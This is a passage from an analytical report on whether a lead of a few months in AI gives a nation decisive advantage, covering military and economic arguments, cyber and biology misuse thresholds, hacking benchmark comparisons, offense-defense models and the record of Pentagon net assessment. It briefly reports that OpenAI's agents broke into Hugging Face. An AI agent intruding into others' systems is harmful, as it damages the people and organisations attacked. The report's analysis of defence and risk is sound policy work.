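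Bostrom compared a project's lead with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He did not name a number of months that would be enough to decide the contest. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead will probably finish it before the next project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none is likely to be far ahead. For a takeoff of several months or a year or two, he thought either result was possible.

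### How a lead could become decisive

Most accounts begin with AI that does AI research. Each model helps to build a better one, which helps even more, and a runaway version of this process is called an intelligence explosion. If two developers follow the same path seven months apart, they stay seven months apart when progress speeds up, but the leader makes much more progress in those months. The lead grows in months only if the follower takes longer to cover the same path, perhaps because it has fewer chips.

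The extra research could then produce new weapons or better military decisions. Against a nuclear power, these would have to defeat its deterrent, which depends on enough of its weapons surviving a first strike for it to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might analyse intelligence well enough to find submarines and missiles, or steer large numbers of autonomous weapons to destroy command centres before anyone can respond. They add that a state could become dangerous just by believing its rival had such abilities, because it might keep its own weapons ready to fire at the first ambiguous warning.

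An attacker would need to be almost perfect to destroy a country's entire nuclear arsenal. Suppose the country has 100 missiles and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one missile survives is still 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). To bring that below 10 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each missile. Blocking launch orders to all the missiles at once would be easier than destroying them one by one, but the attacker could not test this in advance.

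Economic growth is a slower route. Suppose AI lets one country's economy double every year, and an equally large rival begins to grow just as fast seven months later. The leader's economy then stays about 1.5 times as large as the rival's (2 to the power of 7/12). If the rival never gets the technology and grows by 3 per cent a year, the leader's economy is ten times as large after about three and a half years. Growth could therefore make one country dominant if the other couldn't follow, but a delay of a few months would not be enough.

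### The case that months could suffice

The best-known case that a short lead could be decisive is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It argues that automated researchers might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. A side that led by only months could then have AI far more capable than people while its rival's AI was only about as capable as people.

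Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years might give the same superiority that the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were a couple of decades ahead of Iraq's, and it defeated a large army while losing very few soldiers. The comparison probably overstates the role of technology, since Biddle, in his work on force employment, attributes much of Iraq's defeat to the way it used its army.

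Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, asks governments to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic says a lead of this size would be "enormously advantageous", but doesn't claim that it would end the contest. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. In the paper's preferred scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the United States and its allies use the time to secure their networks and set international rules for AI.

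The paper's best evidence comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, and Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025. At that rate, a seven-month head start would allow as many fixes as roughly 11 years at the old pace, although the easily found bugs would run out much sooner. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before the bugs were fixed.

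Anthropic also assumes that armed forces can start using a new model's abilities within weeks, but The Cipher Brief's sources expected this to take years. If the sources are right, most of a 12-month lead could pass before it had any military effect. Anthropic accepts that wider adoption can outweigh a lead. In its second scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028, but the balance of power moves towards China because Chinese companies and armed forces use AI more widely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, since the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors.

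### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement in AI would give its owner control over everyone else. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If progress is continuous, a decisive advantage requires a lead of many levels, and the leader has to keep it while others try to catch up.

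They also point out that military strength depends on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI, so a country might design a superb drone long before it could make enough of them. If two countries can each build 10,000 drones a month and one starts seven months earlier, the leader will have 70,000 before its rival has any. Two years later the totals will be 310,000 and 240,000, a ratio of only 1.3 to one, so the leader's best chance to use its advantage comes early, when it has the fewest drones.

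The trailing country might steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or distillation. Theft would remove the lead in quality but not the lead in compute, because a thief with fewer chips could not run as many copies of the model.

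If stealing failed, a government that expected to lose its independence would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The more decisive a lead looks, the more a rival will risk to prevent it. Such an attack could fail or start a nuclear war, but the leader would have to allow for the attack before counting on its extra months.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small edge in models is supposed to turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He adds that anyone who expects AI to become powerful enough to outweigh all of these must also explain why the United States would still control it.

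The arguments on both sides depend on different premises:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A lead of months produces far better AI | Research speeds up a great deal, and the follower cannot steal or copy the results |
| Far better AI produces overwhelming weapons | Testing, factories and armed forces can move nearly as fast as research |
| Those weapons defeat a nuclear deterrent | The attacker can disable almost every weapon at once and be confident of it beforehand |
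| A lead of 12 to 24 months lets democracies set the rules | The lead lasts, and democracies put AI to use about as fast as China does |
| A small lead never decides anything | Each new model is only somewhat more useful than the one before |
| The follower can always prevent domination | Theft, sabotage or retaliation still works against much better AI |

A lead of months would give control over a nuclear-armed rival only if the first three premises all hold. If each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. They are probably not independent, because AI good enough to transform research would also help to design factories and find submarines. Someone who expects a very large speed-up can therefore consistently believe all three, while someone who expects steady progress can reject them all.

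### Why no number of months can be the threshold

How much better the leader's model is depends on how fast the leader has been improving as well as on the lag:

gap in index points = lag in months × points gained per year / 12

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about six points a year among non-reasoning models. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table shows what a seven-month lag amounts to at each of these rates and at three times the current rate. The last column uses the rule of thumb that a five-point gain roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

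| Points per year | Gap at a seven-month lag | A past improvement of similar size | Difference in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 points | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6 times |
| 14 | 8 points | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 3 times |
| 42 | 25 points | o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 30 times |

If progress tripled, after seven months a follower seven months behind would be using the equivalent of o1-mini (September 2024) against the equivalent of Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The gap would widen from eight points to 25 over those seven months, and it would stop widening only if the follower then sped up just as much.

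Suppose a 25-point gap were enough to decide some contest. The leader would need to be about 50 months ahead at the old rate of progress, 21 months ahead at the current rate and seven months ahead if the current rate tripled. Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead corresponds to 14 to 28 points at the current rate but 42 to 84 at triple that rate, so a one-year lead could become a larger gap in points than a two-year lead is now.

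A fixed lead in points would not work as a threshold either. With a 25-point gap, the leading model might be able to find submarines reliably when the other cannot, but it is also possible that both can or that neither can. Nobody has linked index scores to the outcome of a war or even of a cyberattack. The conversion shows only that a government that has judged a seven-month lead to be enough, or too little, has to revise that judgement whenever the pace of progress changes.

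AI progress could soon speed up. The AI Futures Project predicts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. On that timetable, the value of a month's lead could multiply before the date by which Anthropic wants the lead secured. But the forecasts are unstable. Until this update, even the forecaster with the earliest timeline gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

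### Two leads that did not settle their contests

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, seven times as long as China's average lag in AI. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States kept the city supplied by air, but its monopoly did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

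One reason was that the United States had too few bombs to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. It had only about nine in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading Western Europe, and spies in the American bomb programme helped Soviet scientists catch up sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise all three obstacles in their argument about AI. The American lead may have been decisive against Japan, which had no bomb, no allies left and no way to strike back, although historians still disagree about how far the bombs caused its surrender.

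GPT-4 had one of the longest leads of any recent AI model, which brought OpenAI customers and fame but did not keep competitors from catching up. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no other company's model passed it on Epoch AI's index for nearly a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. For most of that time the best rival was about five points behind. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4, well within the margin of error, and held first place for 40 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all led the index since.

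People who believe in a decisive lead can reasonably reply that neither technology could improve itself. Atomic bombs did not help physicists design better bombs, and GPT-4 could do little of an AI researcher's job. By contrast, Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A developer can also copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has, whereas each bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium. And the United States never tried to use its nuclear monopoly fully, so a more ruthless government might have made it decisive.

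The last point is weaker than the others. A government's reluctance to kill millions of people is part of the contest, and a lead that its holder will not use cannot decide it. The scarcity of bombs may also have a parallel, because although AI can be copied, the drones and missiles it designs have to be manufactured. The difference in self-improvement is real, but it means that past leads can neither confirm nor refute the theory. Better evidence would come from the next year or two. If Chinese models stayed about seven months behind while the gap in points grew quickly, the first premise in the table would look much stronger.

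### How far the leader can slow down

The size of the lead became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower AI progress. Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors, and that safety research needs time to keep up. He wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, then for companies in democratic countries to agree on speed limits, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments.

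Only the second of these steps depends on the lead, because Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei regards being overtaken by China as a serious threat to national security. In his argument, a lead gives a country time to work on safety, even if the extra months would never win it a war.

A seven-month lead is too short for the delay Amodei wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and seven months is only about half of the shorter period. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic asked for in May would be long enough, and Amodei expects tighter chip controls and better security to widen the gap. But he expects this to take three to five years, while the AI Futures Project thinks the critical models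 may arrive in 2027. Unless China also slows down, those models may arrive before the lead has grown.

Amodei (2026) has since made a more modest proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a complete pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and asks for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

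A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", partly because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single company's American competitors therefore set the tightest limit on how long it can delay. If OpenAI or Google is as far ahead of China as Anthropic is, a delay at Anthropic alone barely reduces the national lead, but a law that delayed all three would shorten it.

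Slowing down by a month may shorten a lead by less than a month. ChinaTalk describes a case in which American companies keep developing models at full speed but hold each one for another six months before release. Chinese developers would then have only older models to copy, so the true gap might stay the same or widen. Limiting the compute that American companies use for research would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

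Parrack goes further and argues that the United States could recover from losing its lead of a few months, because its real advantage is in compute. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, if the Chinese company caught up completely, the American one would gain nearly a month on it every month and could rebuild a seven-month lead in about eight months. This assumes that the Chinese company could no longer copy American work and that export controls held. American developers have had far more compute for years but have not yet pulled away.

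How much this matters depends on what China would gain by getting ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual argument for racing as a game between two countries. Each scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other one does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. They lower the score for racing together from 2 to 1 to account for the danger of a hurried race, but racing is still the better choice because 1 is more than 0.

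If the lead gained by racing alone brought useful advantages but not domination, and so scored 2.5 instead of 4, each country would then do better to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. When President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he is assuming the largest possible prize. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a more detailed model of the race in which that assumption leaves the least room for an agreement. In the same model, a trailing country stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

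## Whether ratios apply to misuse actors

A misuse actor, such as a criminal gang or a lone extremist, needs only enough ability to cause one particular harm once, whereas two countries competing over AI each have to keep up with the other. Even if the defenders have a million times as much compute as the misuse actor, it protects them only if it helps them prevent that harm.

### Threshold capabilities

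A threshold capability is an ability that becomes dangerous once an actor reaches a certain level, such as the ability to break into a poorly defended company's network. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that the companies with the largest training budgets would get such an ability first. As chips become cheaper and algorithms improve, smaller companies and eventually individuals could also afford to train a model that has it. Costs can fall quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

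The largest developers' models improve over the same years, so their lead over everyone else may never shrink, but it doesn't stop an individual from using an ability that has become cheap. If ability beyond the threshold adds little to the harm, the case resembles a bounded metric, for which Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier-level ability to spread to many actors. An overall index score gives poor warning of misuse because each harm has its own threshold, and the score doesn't show which thresholds a model has passed.

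Few thresholds are sharp, so a somewhat better model usually raises an attacker's chance of success a little. Even a tiny chance matters if there are many attempts.

### Many attempts

Suppose misuse actors make 1,000 attempts to cause some harm, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^attempts = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

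If misuse actors make 1,000 independent attempts and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance, it is about 10 per cent. The risk is about six times as high in the first case, but defenders stop at least 99.9 per cent of attempts on average in both, and a few hundred trials would probably not show them which case they were in.

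The formula applies to independent attempts, where one failure does not make the others more likely to fail. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that large automated cyberattacks on a target are seldom independent. They repeat the same technique, so they usually all fail or all succeed. If all 1,000 attempts relied on one weakness that had a 0.1 per cent chance of existing, the chance of any success would be 0.1 per cent, not 63 per cent. The average number of successes would still be one, because all 1,000 attempts would succeed if the weakness existed. AI could make attempts more independent by devising a different approach each time.

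Defenders can add layers of protection. If each layer independently stops nine attempts in ten, three layers let through 0.1 per cent of attempts and four let through 0.01 per cent. The fourth layer therefore cuts the risk from 63 per cent to 10 per cent, and attackers would have to make ten times as many attempts to restore the original risk. The benefit is smaller if one administrator's mistake can disable several layers.

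Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defence. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of detection. The chance that anyone gets through undetected is just under 5 per cent, and doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million. The example assumes that defenders who catch an intruder repair every layer the intruder has broken. The speed at which defenders notice and repair damage can therefore matter far more than the number of attackers, and a compute ratio doesn't measure either of them.

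### How long defenders have to prepare

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. Nobody can do this once an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the model back. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones therefore roughly limits how long defenders have to prepare after a new ability appears.

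Epoch AI's average gap of four months since January 2026 corresponds to eight index points. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range because the gap depended on the test. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI cautions that these results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April.

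A four-month lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders four months to prepare only for abilities that have just appeared. If open-weight models passed the threshold for some harm two years ago, defenders have no time left to prepare for it. Defenders could also have less time than the lag, because an attacker might steal a closed model or get around its safeguards.

How long a defender has to look for flaws depends on when it gets access. According to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in late March. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was about as good at finding flaws, on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the model's parameters for another two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Anthropic's partners therefore had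 about five months to look for flaws, while organisations that had to wait for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, had less than three.

Attackers may need longer than the lag, for three reasons:

- **Access.** GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Renting time on someone else's machines is cheap, though. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so this obstacle is a weak one.
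- **Skill.** A user has to recognise the model's mistakes and carry out whatever the model cannot do, which may include delicate physical work.
- **Intent.** Most people who could cause serious harm have no wish to, and those who do may have easier ways to get what they want.

These obstacles could delay some harms by years. But they would barely delay a skilled gang that lacked only a better tool, and defenders have to prepare for the fastest attacker they face, not the average one.

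### Tests of hacking ability

Two results from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but a month earlier the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had placed another leading Chinese model well below the best American ones.

The assessment covered a different model, but the choice of test explains more of the difference. Z.ai's page for its model, *GLM-5.3*, also includes results for Kimi K3. The table combines these results with the official findings.

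| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 80% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 32% | 54.4% | 78% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | No figure | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32 | No figure | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated attacks completed | 1 of 10 | No figure | 6 and 7 of 10 |

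Kimi K3 was less than four points behind on CyberGym but 46 points behind on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym by about 11 tasks out of 1,507, too few to show which model is better.

The averages can also make Kimi K3 look safer than it is. It usually stopped about halfway through the simulated attack, but it finished once in ten tries. If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, 22 tries would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The best American models would need two or three tries for the same chance. An attacker who can pay for about 20 more runs could therefore close much of the gap between the models.

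The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions, which is much easier than defeating a well-protected company. Extra attempts might not help at all with the most severe ExploitBench outcome, but 41 failures cannot rule out a success rate of a few per cent, which would be enough for someone who could try hundreds of times.

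### Flaws that attackers use

AI has found software flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders early access to Mythos. By the time of an early report, researchers in the programme had confirmed 1,726 flaws in open-source software. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* says developers had patched 97.

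A large backlog of flaws need not produce a similar rise in attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by the security firm VulnCheck, found that the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent in the first half of the year from the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks grew by 10 per cent, according to The Next Web. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, compared with a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. They exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

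The percentage fell because the number of published flaws rose quickly, so the drop doesn't mean that attacks became rarer. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that attackers also moved faster, with the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack falling from 120 days to 80. It also reports that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI, or 1.3 per cent, which is about the usual rate.

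These figures suggest that something other than the supply of flaws limited attackers. They already had more flaws than they used, and they may have lacked time, skill or a way to profit from the rest. A count of flaws therefore overstates the danger, much as counting idle chips overstates a country's computing power.

However, VulnCheck's list of AI-found flaws would miss any that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. VulnCheck took the list from Project Glasswing records and a research project at Berkeley, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The figures also stop in June, two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

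### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, someone can get good advice from a model and still be unable to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent up to eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. They also turned off filters meant to block dangerous answers.

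The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models had scored well on written biology tests, so those scores were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a model's help.

The trial does not rule out that AI helps. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

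That uncertainty matters when a single success is enough to cause harm. Suppose that people make 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of success, and that AI multiplies that chance by a factor within the trial's range. The chance of at least one success would go from about 10 per cent to between 7 and 23 per cent. This is only an illustration, since the trial measured separate skills and left out other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

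The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since. These may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their results are not a worst-case estimate. We can also infer little from the trial about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and may need help with only one step.

### When defenders can act first

People who favour totals can accept this and still argue that resources matter. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover dangerous abilities first, which would give them time to build defences. Defenders with more compute can also run more copies of their model, even when an attacker's model is equally good.

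Project Glasswing is the best evidence for this argument. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major software organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Attackers cannot use flaws that developers find and fix first. Known attacks have risen only slightly, as one would expect if early access helped, although attackers may simply have been slow to adopt AI.

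Early access protects an organisation only if it acts in time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that any advantage from greater investment in defence depends on companies actually investing. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty program and 95 per cent install the fix within four months. Attackers can still target the other 500. Making updates automatic might protect those organisations, but using more compute to find flaws will not.

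Some defenders need open-weight models, which complicates the argument. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one such attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more technical staff to deploy a new model than most hospitals do.

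### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Some scholars describe the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, they put the balance at three to one. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) object that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million of defences. They show that the balance can change as both sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same.

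One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker and a defender search the same software at random, and the attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then:

expected usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws, where one unit of effort finds one flaw.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw | Defender's effort compared with that attacker's |
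|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 to 1 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 to 1 |

When both sides raise their effort from 10 to 50, the attacker gains, because each side still misses much of what the other finds. If both raise it further, the defender gains, because few flaws remain for the attacker to find alone. An attacker with one twenty-fifth of the defender's resources can expect to find a way in if the defender has found half the flaws, but has to match the defender's effort if only one flaw is left. More resources help the defender, much as more troops help a government against insurgents, but neither becomes safe at a fixed ratio.

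AI could push both sides through these stages by making searches cheaper. It could also help defenders because both sides may use similar AI tools that find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. But in the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, if the defender finds 90 of 100 flaws and fixes only 30, an attacker can still use the other 70. The model also leaves out flaws added during the search, although programmers constantly write new code.

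The eventual shift towards defence depends on whether defenders can cover nearly every way in. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping its missile and the defender fires one at each, an average of one missile in a salvo of ten gets through. In a salvo of 1,000, about 100 do, so the damage is far greater even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same.

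Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), thinks looking for ways to help defence is more useful than asking which side AI favours. Helping defence can be difficult when both sides use the same tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a program for finding flaws may help both attackers and the people who fix the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Better models might not be enough to reverse that advantage because, as Pilz and colleagues argue, even a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

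## Whether detailed judgment does better than a simple count

Historians could test force ratios because they had hundreds of battles with a known ratio and a known winner. A similar test of net assessment would need many assessments, each written before the event it concerned. The public has only a few famous judgements from Andrew Marshall's office at the Pentagon, and a large body of research comparing experts in other fields with simple formulas.

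### Three famous judgements

In their biography *The Last Warrior*, Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who both worked for Marshall, credit him mainly with forcing a debate about how much military spending burdened the Soviet economy, seeing early that precision weapons would change war, and predicting that China would become a major rival. The political scientist Michael Desch disputes much of this in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, published in The National Interest.

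The judgement about Soviet spending is the one best supported by later evidence. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the military's share of Soviet output to between 11 and 13 per cent, in line with what Marshall and James Schlesinger had argued three years earlier. But the two men had found the CIA's error by comparing two totals, without a detailed study.

Desch doubts that the CIA was as wrong about the Soviet economy as Marshall's admirers say. He also points out that in 1991 Marshall called the agency's estimates the "major foundation" of his office's comparison of military investment. His more serious charge is that Marshall consistently and wrongly believed the Soviet Union used its military resources more efficiently than the United States did. A country that spends too much on its military may still be able to compete for decades if it spends the money well. Marshall could therefore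 have been right about the burden of Soviet military spending and still have misjudged how long the Soviet Union would last.

It is easier to show that Marshall influenced thinking about precision weapons than that he judged them correctly. Soviet officers had written that sensors and accurate long-range weapons would transform war, and Marshall's office made this idea the centre of an American debate about a "revolution in military affairs". *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) quotes a Chinese general, the main author of several of his country's defence white papers, who called Marshall "our great hero" and said that his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote. If Chinese officers invested in precision missiles partly because they had read Marshall, he helped to bring about the change he predicted. Marshall admitted in 1999 that analysts still had no adequate models of what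 information warfare could do.

In the 1990s, most people in Washington expected trade and diplomacy to make China a cooperative power. Marshall's office concluded instead that Chinese leaders meant to build forces that could overturn the American-led order. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) calls this prediction prescient by several decades. It was a good prediction, but Marshall tended to expect long rivalries. In 1972 he wrote that the competition with the Soviet Union was, for planning purposes, "endless", and it ended 19 years later. An analyst who always plans for a dangerous rival will be right whenever one appears, so he deserves less credit for a correct warning than an analyst who also says when there will be no such rival.

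### What outsiders cannot check

Desch complains that Marshall admitted net assessment could not give clear predictions or concrete advice, yet pressed the same policy for decades. Marshall wanted the United States to prepare for a long contest with the Soviet Union and to be ready to win it by force, including with nuclear weapons. A study that makes no definite prediction can support such a policy without risk of being proved wrong.

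Secrecy makes the office's record harder to judge. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), the office ran thousands of war games and produced countless studies. Many were highly classified, and Eliot Cohen, the scholar who had called for better net assessment in the NATO debate, wrote that some went to only one or two readers. Suppose the office made 300 important judgements in 50 years. The three famous ones could be its only successes or the best known of 250 successes. Like the stories of Cortés and Pizarro, these three cases show that success is possible but not how often it happens.

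The people who know the work best often have a stake in its reputation. Desch reports that Krepinevich and Watts's think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, got about 40 per cent of its budget, almost $3 million a year, from the office. Thomas Mahnken, who now leads the think tank, objected when the Pentagon closed the office. Their praise may be deserved, but outsiders cannot check because the studies are secret.

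Desch does suggest one public test, the debate over whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion. Cohen, whom he counts as one of Marshall's protégés, thought the optimists had proved too little. Desch thinks the easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 fits the optimists' view better. That is weak evidence against Cohen, because the coalition fought a less capable army than the Soviet one, in a desert, and had months to prepare.

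### The office since 2025

On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, reassigned its staff of about a dozen and cancelled its research contracts. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that his memo also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities. The office had cost $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion. Senator Jack Reed called the closure "shortsighted". Senator Chuck Grassley called the office "wasteful and ineffective", and other critics had long complained that it neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant threats.

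Hegseth restored the Office of Net Assessment in October 2025 with a lower rank and a smaller budget. A Department of Defense (2026) list of key officials, issued in August, still places it under "Former and Disestablished Positions", perhaps because its director no longer ranks as a senior official. The closure is poor evidence of whether the office's method works, because the public argument was about cost, oversight and priorities rather than how often the office had been right.

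### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared judgement with counting far more thoroughly. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which experts predicted an outcome, such as whether a prisoner would commit another crime, and a formula predicted the same outcome from a few recorded facts. The formula did about as well as the experts or better in all but one study.

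William Grove and four colleagues repeated the exercise in 2000 with 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the cutoff for a clear difference, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they could use interviews, even though an interview seems to offer the kind of detail that a formula misses.

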